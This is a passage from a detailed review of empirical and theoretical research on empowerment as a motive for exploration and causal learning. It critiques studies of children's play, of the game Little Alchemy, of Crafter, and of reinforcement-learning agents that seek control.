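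Guessing doesn't explain the children's choices for play quite as well as their choices for work. If 63% of the children had guessed and the rest had answered as the adults did, 39 would have chosen the matched machine for work, 22 the one-size machine and 19 the random one, close to the actual 39, 25 and 16. For play, the numbers would have been 34, 23 and 23, but they were actually 25, 27 and 28. This gap is small enough to be due to chance, though it may mean that children care less about control when they play.

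Adults' preferences shifted between work and play much as children's did. From work to play, the matched machine lost 17.5 percentage points among children and 16 among adults, while the random machine gained 15 and 13 points respectively. If play makes people more willing to accept randomness, it does so for adults as well as children. Adults in the picture maze had also spent a long time in its random region. Some of the shift could come from asking two similar questions, because people may assume that the answers should differ.

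The random machine doesn't clearly offer more information gain than the others. A child might start with no expectations, learn about each slot separately and see three stars from each. The next star from a slot would then provide 0.21 bits of information about how that slot works if the first three were all different, and 0.20 bits if they were all the same. This child would have almost no reason to prefer any machine, which fits the even split. A child who had recognised the random machine as random would have very little left to learn from it, while one who still suspected a hidden pattern would have a reason to keep trying it.

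Children's beliefs about the random machine are therefore crucial. *What's in the Box?* reports three experiments in which preschoolers' decisions to explore uncertain things depended on what they expected to find, what the possible outcomes were, and whether exploring would improve their knowledge. If older children are similar, those who chose the random machine to learn must have thought there was something to find out. The researchers could have asked them whether, with practice, they would be able to make whichever size they wanted.

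Children may also invent their own goals when they play. In *Not Playing by the Rules*, four- and five-year-olds acted efficiently when they had a job to do, but in play they made unnecessary effort, such as jumping for a target that was out of reach or searching a larger area than they needed to. They still went about these harder tasks sensibly, jumping straight up or searching neighbouring places in order. With the star machines, one child might want to guess the next random size, and another might want a row of identical stars. Each could have a good reason for choosing a machine with little empowerment, but the group's choices would look random.

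### Two features at once

In everyday life, people often control only part of what an action does, and the rest is left to chance. Yiu and colleagues' second study tested whether 66 children in the same age range and 60 adults could find the controllable part. It used two machines with three slots each. On the size machine, the slot determined the star's size, while its brightness was random. The reverse was true on the brightness machine.

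This time participants operated the machines themselves. They had 18 stars, which they used in sets of three, and could put at most three into each of the six slots, so everyone put exactly three into every slot. This gave all participants the same amount of evidence, but they could choose only the order. The study therefore can't show which machine they would have explored without these limits.

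The random features could easily look controllable. Among a machine's nine stars, each level of the random feature appeared three times, in random order. With only three stars per slot, the apparent mutual information between such a feature and the choice of slot averages 0.49 bits by chance. Only 13% of the possible arrangements show no connection, while 1 in 280 match the slots perfectly, as the controllable feature did. Participants therefore had to look for a strong connection.

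They then made new things, as in the first study. According to the paper, each person was assigned questions about either size or brightness, but the reported percentages make sense only if everyone answered both.

| Task | Blind choice | Children correct | Adults correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra-large star | 12.5% | 45.5% | 63% |
| Extra-bright star | 12.5% | 42% | 70% |
| Large hat | 17% | 59% | 72% |
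| Small hat | 17% | 53% | 65% |
| Bright bulb | 17% | 55% | 77% |
| Dark bulb | 17% | 55% | 58% |
| Which machine to keep for making bigger things | 50% | 73% | 80% |
| Which machine to keep for making brighter things | 50% | 71% | 88% |

Both groups did much better than chance. This was easy to do on the first six tasks, because people could get some answers right by matching the slot to the request, such as using the large slot to make a large hat. The last two questions are about the machine alone. Nearly three quarters of the children answered each correctly, so most seem to have noticed which feature each machine controlled.

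Even so, the study doesn't test a preference for empowerment, because both machines give the same amount. Each makes nine combinations of size and brightness, or 3.17 bits of variety. Knowing the slot leaves 1.58 bits of uncertainty about the random feature, so each machine gives 1.58 bits of empowerment. The machines are also equal in variety and reliability, so neither novelty nor efficacy favours one over the other.

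The two machines differ only if we count outcomes by a single feature. For size alone, the size machine gives 1.58 bits and the brightness machine gives none. For brightness alone, these values are reversed. The researchers chose which feature mattered by asking for bigger or brighter things. Participants then had to ignore variety that they could see but not control. That is an achievement for a five-year-old, and people must do it to judge their own empowerment correctly. But a participant who wanted only to give the elf boss the right object would also have had to ignore that variety.

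Yiu and colleagues conclude from the two studies that children and adults sought out the machines with the most variable and controllable effects. The adults' choices in the first study of which machine to keep support this conclusion. The children's choice of a machine for work supports it more weakly, and their choice for play doesn't support it.

### Testing for a wish for control

Mistry and Liljeholm came closer to testing whether people want control for its own sake, because their casino players did not have to produce any particular token. When every slot machine had the same average payoff, players earned about the same in rooms with control as in rooms without it ($10.84 and $10.72), but control could still help them if the tokens' values changed. Researchers could remove that motive with the star machines by asking people to choose a machine before filling any orders and telling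 them that no orders will ever come.

Researchers could also let a computer choose the slots, as in the casino's auto-play rooms. If people preferred the matched machine only when they chose the slots themselves, a liking for varied stars or orderly machines would not explain that preference well.

A fourth machine could test whether variety and unpredictability have equal weight. Each of its three slots would produce one of two sizes at random, for six sizes in all. A person could decide whether the star was small, medium or large, but not its exact size. The machine would have 2.58 bits of variety, of which 1 bit is beyond the person's control, so it would provide 1.58 bits of empowerment, the same as the matched machine. People who care more about variety than reliability should prefer the new machine, and people who care more about reliability should prefer the matched one. If people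 seek empowerment itself, they should like these two machines equally, and both more than the one-size or the random machine.

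## Does empowerment explain how people explore open-ended games?

The star machines had a handful of slots, and the elf boss decided what to make. In an open-ended game, players have hundreds of possible actions and choose their own aims, which is closer to how people explore outside a laboratory. Players in several such games have tended to do things that increase their control. But researchers have measured control in very different ways. Also, a player who only wants to discover new things still has good reason to seek control, because it leads to more discoveries.

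### Counting what an element leads to

In the online game Little Alchemy 2, players start with water, fire, earth and air and combine two elements at a time. A successful combination permanently adds a new element to their collection. For example, fire and earth make lava, and much later, life and clay make a human. The game has 720 elements, but only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible pairs (about one in 75) produce anything.

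*Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game* (Brändle, Stocks and colleagues, 2023) analysed 4.7 million combinations that 29,493 players tried over three weeks. The average player tried 158 combinations and found 51 of the 720 elements, while nine players found all of them. The game offers no rewards, so the researchers assume that players explore for its own sake.

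An element's empowerment here is the number of different elements it can help make. A human can lead to 83 others, including a hacker and a ninja, while an alien leads only to a UFO. A combination is as empowering as the element it produces, so combining life and clay, which makes a human, scores 83, while combining life and space, which makes an alien, scores 1.

This count is related to channel capacity but isn't the same. Suppose a player owned every other element and had to combine one of them with the human. There would be 84 possible results, counting failure as one, so the choice would give log₂ 84, or 6.4, bits of empowerment. The same choice with the alien would give 1 bit. The human is 83 times as empowering as the alien by the researchers' count, but only about six times in bits. The count also includes elements that a player can't make yet because they don't own the other ingredient.

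The game also cannot separate control from variety, because the same pair of elements always gives the same result. Someone who likes variety and someone who likes control would both want the human. The game has no equivalent of the random star machine, such as an element that turned into 83 different things by chance.

Players don't know these counts, so Brändle and colleagues used two neural networks to approximate what a person might guess. The networks worked from numerical descriptions of the elements' names, which another program had derived from the way Wikipedia articles use the words. One network estimated the chance that a pair would produce anything, and the other estimated which element it would produce. The researchers trained them on part of the game and used only their predictions for pairs outside that part. The estimated value of a combination is

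Empowerment = P(success) × Σ P(element) × (number of elements it leads to)

If a pair has a 60% chance of working, and would then be equally likely to make a human or an alien, its value is 0.6 × (0.5 × 83 + 0.5 × 1), or 25.2. The networks' values for the elements correlated at 0.83 with the true values.

### What players chose

The researchers compared empowerment with several rival accounts:

- The uncertainty model prefers elements that the player has seldom used. An element's value is √(log T/(t + 1)), where T is the number of attempts so far and t is how many of them used that element. After 100 attempts, an element that the player has never used is worth 2.15, and one they have used nine times is worth 0.68.
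- The recency model prefers elements that the player has just used.
- The success-only model prefers pairs that are likely to produce something, no matter what.
- The random model picks any two elements, and the oracle knows the whole game and always makes something new.

For each combination that a player tried, the researchers randomly drew another that the player could have tried instead. They then tested how well each model predicted which of the two the player had chosen. A model that combined empowerment and uncertainty did better than either alone, with a weight of 0.38 for empowerment and 0.22 for uncertainty. The uncertainty result is hard to interpret, because in tests on simulated players the researchers could not fully distinguish choosing by uncertainty from choosing at random. When they added recency to the model, it had a much larger weight (1.76), partly because elements from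 a failed attempt stay in the game's work area, but the weight for empowerment hardly changed.

Players were also more likely to use a new element immediately if it was empowering, and more likely to keep playing if they had recently made empowering elements. Recent successes in themselves made players less likely to continue, perhaps because people like to stop after finding something.

### Options or discoveries?

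A player who only wanted each attempt to work would choose many of the same combinations as a player seeking empowerment, because a failed combination can't lead to further ones. To control for this, Brändle and colleagues compared successful choices only with successful alternatives, and failed choices only with failed ones. Empowerment still predicted what players chose, but with a weight of just 0.08. In another analysis, which included the estimated chance of success as a separate factor, the weight was 0.12. These analyses calculated empowerment differently from the main one, so the weights aren't strictly comparable, but much of the original effect probably came from a preference for combinations that work. With millions of attempts, even a very small effect is statistically reliable.

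The remaining effect could come from players who plan ahead to collect as many elements as possible. Such players should make a human early because it can be used to produce many other elements. None of the rival models represents this strategy, since the uncertainty model depends only on past use and the success-only model depends only on the next result. These players would also keep playing after finding a human, because they would still have many elements to collect.

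Brändle and colleagues then ran a controlled experiment with two smaller games. Both had 345 elements to discover and the same underlying combinations. In Tiny Alchemy, 97 people saw ordinary names and pictures. In Tiny Pixels, 98 people saw scrambled pictures with nonsense names such as "Vode" and "Froint", so they could not guess what an element might do.

People gave up sooner in Tiny Pixels, after an average of 159 attempts and 28 elements, than in Tiny Alchemy, where they averaged 466 attempts and 89 elements. Empowerment predicted choices in Tiny Alchemy, with a weight of 0.30, but not in Tiny Pixels, where its weight was slightly negative (−0.05). The weight for uncertainty was 0.09 in both games.

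This shows that people used their knowledge of the world to pick out empowering combinations. It doesn't show why they wanted them, because the nonsense words made it impossible to act on any motive that requires foresight, including the collector's. Both groups also earned 10 cents for every element they discovered, so someone who cared only about money had good reason to favour elements that would lead to further discoveries.

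*Uncertainty-driven little alchemists* (Brändle, Kessler and colleagues, 2024) found that children relied less on empowerment and more on uncertainty than adults did, and that the difference shrank with age. A follow-up experiment indicated that the children had different strategies, not just different expectations about what the elements would do. This fits the results from the star machines, where adults preferred the matched machine for play but children chose all three about equally often. However, if uncertainty-guided play is as hard to tell from random play in children as it was in the larger study, some of the difference between children and adults may again be noise.

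The same analysis can give a high empowerment weight to a player that is just good at the game. In *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively*, Pan, Xie and Wilson (2025) had four language models from 2024 try to discover elements in Little Alchemy 2, with 500 attempts per game. Three found between 9 and 35 elements on average, fewer than the human average of 42, and had empowerment weights close to zero. The fourth, OpenAI's o1, found 177 elements and had a higher weight than people did. The models had been told to make discoveries, so we would expect a high weight from one that plans well. Good planning could also explain a high weight in people.

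### Learning a hidden rule

Little Alchemy players already have most of the causal knowledge they use in the game. To find out whether people learn from exploring, Dai and Gopnik (2025), in *Understand Intrinsic Motivation in Causal Learning Through Intrinsically Motivated Exploration*, gave adults unfamiliar rules to discover and then tested what they had learned.

In the first experiment, 41 people combined pictures of coloured flowers, crystals, mushrooms and leaves in a magic pot. Each picture showed one to five objects. The hidden rule was that the larger group took on the colour of the smaller one, so five blue leaves and two red crystals would make red leaves. Participants explored for up to ten minutes, then answered 12 questions about combinations they hadn't seen.

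In the second experiment, 40 people built objects by choosing a colour, a shape and a texture, and put them on a "blicket detector", a machine that responds to some objects and not others. One, two or three of these features mattered, depending on the game. The detector went off 80% of the time if all the relevant features were right and 20% of the time otherwise. Each person played 18 games of 30 attempts and named the features they thought mattered after each game.

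Dai and Gopnik calculated entropy, information gain and empowerment for both experiments, then asked which measures predicted what people tried next and which predicted correct answers. The table gives their results as odds ratios. The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. An odds ratio of 1.41 means the odds are 1.41 times as high when a measure is one standard deviation higher. A ratio of 1 means no association.

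| Measure | Magic pot: next choice | Magic pot: correct answers | Detector: next choice | Detector: correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | 1.49 | 1.41 | 1.56 | 2.10 |
| "Information gain" | 1.12 | 0.94 (not reliable) | 1.36 | 1.66 |
| Entropy | 1.10 | 0.99 (not reliable) | 0.87 | 0.97 (not reliable) |

Empowerment was the only measure that predicted correct answers in both experiments. In the first, the effect was modest. A typical participant with average empowerment had about a 75% chance of getting each question right, compared with 81% for one whose empowerment was one standard deviation higher. That is a difference of less than one question out of 12. Adding all three measures together didn't reliably improve the predictions (p = 0.084), so this result needs replication.

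The comparison with information gain is also misleading, because the measure given that name in the first experiment is a novelty count. It adds up log(1 + N)/N for everything a person tried, where N is the number of times they tried it. A combination contributes 0.69 after one attempt and 0.55 after two, so the total favours trying many things once. It gives no extra weight to a combination that would show which of two possible rules is correct. The first experiment therefore suggests that novelty doesn't predict learning, but it provides little evidence about information gain in the usual sense.

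For the detector, Dai and Gopnik defined information gain in the usual way, as the reduction in uncertainty about which features mattered. Under this definition, information gain predicted correct answers too. Empowerment had a higher odds ratio, but the paper's standard errors imply a 95% range of about 1.5 to 2.9 for empowerment and 1.5 to 1.9 for information gain. These ranges overlap too much to show that empowerment was the better predictor. People who scored highly on both measures did especially well.

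It is also unclear whether empowerment led to knowledge or knowledge led to empowerment. In any one game, the detector worked the same way for everyone, so differences between participants must have come from what they tried or believed. A person who knew the rule could make the detector go off either 80% or 20% of the time, which gives 0.28 bits of empowerment. Someone who discovered the rule early could switch the detector on and off fairly reliably for the rest of the game, and would also name the right features at the end. The paper gives the standard formula for channel capacity but doesn't specify which states and actions went into it, so it is hard to judge how much this matters.

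People's choices of what to try next avoid part of this problem, because they come before the final answers. Participants favoured empowering actions in both experiments. But Dai and Gopnik had asked them to find the rule and offered a bonus for doing well, so participants may have preferred actions with clear results because these helped them do the task. Dai and Gopnik acknowledge this and suggest using free play without bonuses.

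### Free play in Crafter

Crafter, a simpler game similar to Minecraft, comes close to that. Players walk around a grid, look for food and water, fight monsters and make tools. Some steps depend on others. For example, a player needs wood to make a pickaxe and a pickaxe to mine coal. A player who dies starts again in a new world with nothing.

In *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration*, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2026) analysed the play of 26 children aged 8 to 12 and 24 adults. Participants watched a short video about the controller and could then play for up to 20 minutes. They were given no goal, and the game showed no score, but the researchers recorded how much of the map each person visited and how many "achievements" they reached, such as collecting a drink or making a sword.

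The researchers also trained three kinds of artificial agent for a million steps each. One earned rewards for visiting varied states, another for reaching unfamiliar regions, and the third for achievements. A fourth kind acted at random. None of the agents earned rewards for empowerment, because calculating it would have taken too much computing power.

Adults did better than both kinds of curious agent on every measure of exploration, and better than children on all but one. Children did about as well as the agents that sought unfamiliar regions, but covered more of the map. In an earlier version of the paper, *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2025), the agents needed over 100 times as many interactions as people to reach similar scores.

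The researchers then calculated three measures from each player's record:

- Entropy was the variety of states the player visited.
- Information gain was another novelty count, averaged over the player's actions. The first time a player tried an action in a given state added 0.69, the second time added 0.41, and the tenth added 0.10.
- Empowerment was experienced empowerment, calculated from the results the player had seen so far and then added up over all states.

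A state consisted of what the player was facing, what they were carrying and any improvement in their health or supplies. The researchers left out actions that only moved the player around.

Adults with higher scores on any of the three measures reached more achievements. Among children, entropy and empowerment correlated positively with overall achievements, but information gain did not. The adult result for information gain seems fragile, since the 2025 version, with the same numbers of participants, reported no significant correlation.

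The three measures also changed differently during play. People's information gain fell as they ran out of easy things to try. Entropy rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment rose steadily. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that entropy may be a more useful guide early in exploration and empowerment later, once a player has seen most states but is still learning to control them.

### What a total over states measures

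These patterns depend heavily on the decision to add up empowerment over states. Empowerment originally meant how much control an agent has in a single state, but a total over states also depends on how many the agent has experienced. Suppose one player has visited 10 states and knows how to choose among four results in each (2 bits per state). Another has visited 40 states and can choose between only two results in each (1 bit per state). The second player has less control in each state but a higher total, 40 bits against 20.

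Trying one action in a useless state can add more to the total than investigating that state thoroughly. The researchers treated an untried action as equally likely to lead to any state. After a player tries one action in a new state, the formula therefore counts two distinguishable options, one with a known result and one with an unpredictable result, which together are worth almost 1 bit. If the player then tries everything else and finds that no action has any effect, the value drops to zero.

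The entropy and empowerment curves could also differ because of their formulas. If a player visits states equally often, entropy is the logarithm of the number of states, so it rises by only 1 bit each time that number doubles. Going from 100 visited states to 400 raises entropy from 6.6 bits to 8.6. If each state adds 1 bit of empowerment, the same change raises total empowerment from 100 bits to 400. So a player who kept finding new states at a constant rate, with no change of motive, would also show entropy levelling off and empowerment rising steadily. All groups in the study showed this pattern, including agents whose rewards never changed.

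Differences in playing time make the comparison more uneven. People who play longer have more time to reach achievements and add states to their total empowerment, but their average information gain tends to fall because more of their actions are repeats. Participants could stop whenever they liked, and adults took over 2,700 actions on average, while children took over 1,300. The correlations relate each measure to each exploration score separately, so they don't show whether empowerment predicts achievements among people who played for the same time or visited the same number of states.

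### A motive or a by-product?

The studies use the same few names for quite different quantities.

| Task | "Empowerment" | Main rival measure | What the measures predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little Alchemy 2 | Expected number of further elements | How seldom the player has used an element | Next choice, and whether play continued |
| Magic pot | Channel capacity from actions to states | Novelty of what the person tried | Next choice, and later answers |
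| Blicket detector | Channel capacity from actions to states | Reduction in uncertainty about the rule | Next choice, and later answers |
| Crafter | Experienced empowerment, added up over states | Novelty of actions, averaged | Success at exploring |

A preference between available options is better evidence of a motive than a correlation with success, because success can produce control as a by-product. The Little Alchemy and Dai and Gopnik studies both found such preferences. They show that people take future control into account, but they don't show that people value it apart from the discoveries, answers or money it brings. The Crafter results are weaker evidence because they are correlations with success, although Crafter's players had the fewest outside reasons to seek control.

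In Crafter, an agent's score on a measure did not reveal whether it had been rewarded for that measure. The agents that sought unfamiliar regions ended up with more total empowerment than the children, although they were not rewarded for empowerment. The agents rewarded for visiting varied states had the lowest entropy of the three trained kinds, probably because they were responding to screen details that the researchers' simplified states left out. Lidayan and colleagues write that empowerment appeared to drive people's performance, but the same evidence would fit people who were mainly looking for new things.

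Children may also have been pursuing goals. Ten of them talked to themselves enough for the researchers to analyse what they said, and those who more often stated goals, such as "I need meat!", reached more achievements per life (r = 0.80). The proportion of questions showed no such relationship. The sample is tiny, and successful players may have had more to talk about. But a child who wants to make a sword has to collect materials and build a table, and gains control over many other things along the way.

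The ranking of the measures can also change with the definition. *Evaluating Agents without Rewards* (Matusch, Ba and Hafner, 2020) compared artificial agents' play in three Atari games and Minecraft with recordings of people. The overlap between the screens an agent saw and those people saw correlated most strongly with the agent's entropy (0.89), followed by information gain (0.79) and empowerment (0.66). Empowerment here meant exercised control, which depends on the actions an agent actually takes. The comparison also favoured entropy, since an agent that visits more screens has more chances to match the human ones.

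Agents that seek empowerment don't behave much like the people in Crafter. Mantiuk and colleagues' agents, for example, tended to stay where they already had control. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) proved that this preference can make an agent give up information for good. In the paper's example, a machine has an alarm that may ring once or never. At the start, an agent can either find out whether the alarm will ever ring, which permanently turns off the machine's display, or keep the display, whose digits it can control. An agent that maximizes its average empowerment always keeps the display.

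People may combine a wish for control with curiosity, as the mixture of empowerment and uncertainty in Little Alchemy suggests. Or they may want to control a wider range of things, which is closer to the total in Crafter than to empowerment in a single situation. An agent seeking this total would have to leave familiar places, because staying there would add little to it. Lidayan and colleagues didn't train such an agent, so we don't know whether it would explore as people do.

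## Does seeking empowerment produce accurate causal knowledge?

The simulated agents that sought empowerment tended to stay where they already had control, which is a poor way to learn about anything else. Yet Gopnik claims that an agent that learns an accurate causal model of the world "will necessarily increase their empowerment", and that increasing empowerment will make the model more accurate, even if the model remains implicit. Yiu and colleagues repeat both claims. *Empowerment and Causal Learning*, a workshop abstract, suggests only that empowerment may be an especially promising reward for artificial agents that need to discover causal structure.

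An agent that learns causal relationships tends to gain empowerment, if "empowerment" means the control the agent knows it has. Raising empowerment doesn't generally improve the agent's causal model, but seeking control can be a good way to choose experiments.

### Two directions of fit

Philosophers describe beliefs as having a mind-to-world direction of fit, like a map, which the mapmaker corrects if it differs from the town. They describe intentions as having a world-to-mind direction of fit, like an architect's plan, because the builder corrects the house if it differs from the plan.

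Gopnik argues that people can increase their empowerment either by changing their beliefs to match the world, as scientists do, or by changing the world to match their wishes, as engineers do. For example, someone might discover that a dimmer's knob turns, or replace a plain switch with a dimmer. People can also engineer social arrangements. In Gopnik's example, a teacher can make a hundred students turn up in room 100 at 4 by emailing them the time and place of the class.

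Gaining causal knowledge and gaining empowerment often go together. For example, a person who understands wiring can install a dimmer. Yiu and colleagues consider a better causal model by far the most effective way to gain empowerment. But an agent can also gain empowerment without learning anything, as when a tenant who already understands dimmers moves to a flat that has them. Klyubin and colleagues (2005) list two ways to maximize empowerment, and neither requires a better model. An agent can move to places where its actions have less noisy results, or it can change the sensors and body parts it uses to perceive and act.

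### Does a better model increase empowerment?

Channel capacity depends only on how likely each outcome is after each action. If those probabilities reflect how the world actually works, the agent's beliefs don't affect it. For example, a person who discovers that the knob on their dimmer turns has the same actual empowerment as before.

This is true even of knowledge that leads to engineering. Someone with a plain switch could go to a shop, buy a dimmer and wire it in. Over a long enough time horizon, this sequence of actions already counts towards their actual empowerment, even if they don't know how to do the wiring. Learning how lets them deliberately choose a sequence they could already physically perform. Learning therefore increases usable empowerment, which is the control an agent can deliberately exercise given what it knows.

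Klyubin and colleagues pointed out that knowing the state of a channel can increase its capacity, as when the person on the stairs, who already understood the wiring, learned the position of the upper switch. Salge and colleagues state that knowing more never lowers empowerment on average. This principle also applies to someone who doesn't know how a device works, if we treat the unknown workings as part of the hidden state.

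Suppose a person finds an unfamiliar dial with eight settings and thinks it equally likely to be a reliable dimmer or to pick one of eight brightnesses at random. They should expect the brightness they choose about 56% of the time and each of the other seven about 6% of the time, which gives them 0.78 bits of experienced empowerment. After enough turns, they will know whether they have 3 bits or none. The average of these is 1.5 bits, so learning the truth raises their experienced empowerment by 0.72 bits on average, but half the time it lowers it to zero.

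"Necessarily" is therefore too strong. On average, an accurate model raises experienced empowerment or leaves it unchanged, provided that the agent assigned the right probability to each possibility beforehand. Someone who felt certain that the wheel-of-fortune dial worked can only lose experienced empowerment by learning the truth, though they are better off knowing it. Some causal knowledge, such as how the moon moves the tides, also makes no difference to empowerment because it doesn't let anyone control the outcome.

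### Does more empowerment improve the model?

An agent can have a lot of empowerment while knowing little about most of its environment. Salge and colleagues say this is perfectly satisfactory for an agent that seeks empowerment, but not for a curious one. In Viteri and colleagues' alarm example, an agent has to choose between knowledge and empowerment. Inspection mode reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but permanently turns off the display, while play mode keeps the display on.

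The agent can't affect the alarm, which rings after an unknown delay if it rings at all. In play mode, the agent can press buttons to choose between two digits, and the chosen digit appears in one of two colours at random. Display steps alternate with alarm steps. The agent would notice the alarm in either mode, but if it skips inspection, it can't go back. It already knows exactly how the display works, so it only has the alarm to learn about.

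If the agent uses both digits equally often, the display produces four equally likely combinations of digit and colour, or 2 bits of variety. One bit comes from the random colour, which leaves 1 bit of empowerment. The agent has no control during alarm steps, so play mode provides an average of half a bit per step. Inspection mode provides none. If the agent inspects with probability s, its average empowerment in the long run is

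(1 − s)/2 bits per step

Average empowerment is highest when s is zero, so every agent that maximizes it skips inspection. Viteri and colleagues prove that this result doesn't depend on how many steps ahead the agent looks when it calculates empowerment. It also holds if the agent gives early rewards more weight than later ones. By contrast, an agent that maximizes information gain over any fixed number of steps always inspects.

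How much the empowerment seeker loses depends on the standard we use. Viteri and colleagues require the agent's evidence to be reliable in every possible world, including one where the alarm rings after a million steps. Until it rings, an agent in play mode can't distinguish that world from one where the alarm never rings. Any rule the agent uses to guess will therefore be wrong at least half the time in one of the two worlds.

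The average loss is much smaller. For rewards that depend on beliefs, Viteri and colleagues assume a 50% chance that the alarm never rings, with each extra step of delay half as likely as the last. After ten silent alarm steps, an agent with these beliefs would put the chance of a later alarm at 1 in 1,025. Over unlimited time, the total information gain averages 2 bits in both modes. The agent in play mode eventually learns almost everything, but it never gets the guarantee that inspection would have provided immediately.

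Gopnik could also reply that inspection reveals only whether an event will happen, not which intervention would change it, so it doesn't provide causal knowledge. But suppose inspection instead revealed whether the machine's heater drives its fan, and the agent couldn't operate either in any mode. That would be causal knowledge, since a mechanic could intervene on the heater and see whether the fan responded. The agent's empowerment in each mode would be the same as before, so it would still keep the display.

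### Rewarding gains instead of levels

Gopnik and Yiu and colleagues often refer to empowerment gain, but Viteri and colleagues' proof concerns the level of empowerment. Rewarding gain could mean several things, only some of which would change the agent's choice.

The simplest reward is the change in empowerment from one moment to the next. These changes add up to the final level minus the starting level, because the intermediate levels cancel. The agent starts from the same situation whichever mode it chooses. It ends with an average of half a bit of empowerment in play mode and none in inspection mode, so it still has a reason to choose play.

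If an agent were rewarded for increases in empowerment but not penalized for decreases, it could earn 3 bits by walking into a room with a dimmer, leave, and walk in again. It could repeat this indefinitely without learning anything.

A more promising reward would count only increases in experienced empowerment that come from learning. An agent would then have a reason to leave a familiar dimmer, because it has already discovered all the control the dimmer provides. If it could anticipate what it might learn, it would also have a reason to test the unfamiliar dial, since the test is worth 0.72 bits on average. This behavior is more like a toddler experimenting with a stick than staying in the best-known room is.

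In the alarm example, however, such an agent would be indifferent between playing with the display, which would teach it nothing new, and learning about the alarm, which would not give it any more control. Rewarding gains from learning thus removes the agent's reason to avoid inspecting the alarm, but it would still need some curiosity about things it can't control to have a reason to inspect it.

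### What a model built for control leaves out

Salge and colleagues describe the smallest context that gives an agent as much average empowerment as full knowledge of the world's state would. For the person at the bottom of the stairs, this context would include the position of the upper switch but not the colour of the walls. An agent could use such contexts to develop an understanding of the world in terms of what it can do there.

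*Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach, 2026) analyses how agents might learn representations of this kind. The agents choose among skills, which are ways of behaving over many steps, and empowerment is the channel capacity from the choice of skill to a later state. While the agent practises, another part of the program tries to infer which skill the agent used from the starting state and a later state. The program has to represent both states to do this well.

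The forward representation of the starting state captures what the agent can bring about from there. Two places in a maze that differ only in the colour of the walls have the same forward representation. The backward representation of the later state captures how the agent could have arrived there. Suppose an agent walks up to a door that is open half the time and locked the other half. The open and locked situations have the same backward representation because the agent reaches them in the same way. Their forward representations differ because an open door gives the agent more control over what happens next.

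Bastankhah and colleagues prove that an agent can maximize empowerment with representations that ignore everything irrelevant to control. The proof assumes that the program's guesses are as good as possible and that the representations keep only what those guesses require. Under further assumptions, the representations also preserve everything relevant to control. In simulated tasks with severe noise, these representations helped agents earn substantially higher rewards.

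This partly supports Gopnik's view. By acting, the agent learns to ignore misleading details without an external reward or a pre-collected dataset. Bastankhah and colleagues describe the result as an "implicit, control-centric model of the world" and relate it to the emphasis on intervention in research on causal learning.

But a model limited to what the agent controls omits much of what a causal model contains. The woman with the sunglasses can't change the weather, so her representation could leave out the sunshine that powers her neighbour's fountain. She would then be unable to explain why the fountain stops, or predict what would happen if someone covered the solar panel.

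The forward representation can omit even facts about the agent's own actions. In one version of a game, button A might make a character jump and button B make it crouch, while another version swaps the buttons. Both versions offer the same outcomes, so by Bastankhah and colleagues' theorem they have the same forward representation. The agent still presses the right button in each version, but its knowledge of which button causes a jump is in its skills rather than in the forward representation.

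The features relevant to control also change with the agent's abilities. Bastankhah and colleagues object that representations learned for one task may discard features that another task requires, and a similar objection applies to control. Someone who can't reach a ceiling hatch doesn't need to know whether it is locked, but will need to know after buying a ladder.

### Combining empowerment with causal discovery

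An agent doesn't have to learn causes through empowerment alone. Cao, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Empowerment Gain through Causal Structure Learning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, combined it with existing methods for discovering causal structure. They expected a causal model to give an agent better control, and better control to produce data that would improve the model. Their procedure has three steps:

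1. The agent collects data and learns two models of its environment. The dense model uses every variable to predict what will happen next. The causal model has a mask, a table of ones and zeros that determines which variables can affect which others.
2. The agent looks for actions that offer more empowerment according to the causal model than according to the dense model. It uses the new data to correct the mask, then explores again with the corrected version.
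3. The agent uses the causal model to carry out tasks. Besides the reward for the task, it earns a curiosity reward for reaching situations that the dense model predicts better than the causal one.

The researchers call the quantities in the second step "empowerment gain", but the step compares two models at the same moment rather than measuring a rise in empowerment over time.

They tested how well the agent recovered the causal connections among simulated objects that affect one another's colours. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of reported connections that are real with the share of real connections that the agent found. A perfect score is 1. Of the two existing methods, CDL tests whether variables are independent and REG penalizes unnecessary connections.

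| Pattern of causes | CDL | Full procedure with independence tests | REG | Full procedure with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Several causes of one effect | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Densely connected | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.93 |

The procedure matched or improved on both methods, and it helped most when there were many connections to find. Each score is an average of only four runs. A longer version of the paper, *Towards Empowerment Gain through Causal Structure Learning in Model-Based RL* (2025), also compares it with a third method, GRADER, which scored slightly higher (0.98) than either version of the procedure on the densely connected pattern.

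It is much less clear that empowerment produced the improvement. When the researchers implemented the second step, they left two entropy terms out of its formula. The remaining term measures how much the two models' predictions differ. An agent that maximizes it will look for actions for which their predictions differ, whether or not those actions give it many options. A scientist might choose experiments the same way to decide between two theories, so this reward is closer to curiosity than its name suggests. The initial data in the first step also came from a reward for differences between models.

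In the longer version, the researchers remove or replace parts of the procedure, but they measure the effect on task success, not on the accuracy of the causal connections. A better test would let another agent collect the same amount of additional data by seeking information gain or acting at random, then compare the resulting masks.

The task results support the expectation that causal models improve control. Agents that used the procedure with independence tests earned higher rewards than agents with dense models in all three main environments, one of which required a robot arm to pick up and stack objects. They also did better than CDL, another causal method. But when the researchers removed the curiosity reward from the object-matching tasks, the agents performed only about as well as CDL, so their advantage over it seems to have depended on curiosity.

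### Control over one's own models

Reinforcement-learning researchers usually treat empowerment as a property of situations in the outside world. Yiu and colleagues point out that an agent's internal model isn't normally one of the things it can choose to change, even though improving the model may be its best way to gain control. The extended measure that Dai and colleagues propose, representational empowerment, fills this gap. It is the channel capacity from an agent's edits to the models it will have afterwards:

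Representational empowerment = max I(U;Z), over all probability distributions of edits

Here U is a sequence of edits to a model, such as adding, removing or refining a part. Z is the resulting model and a library of parts the agent can reuse elsewhere.

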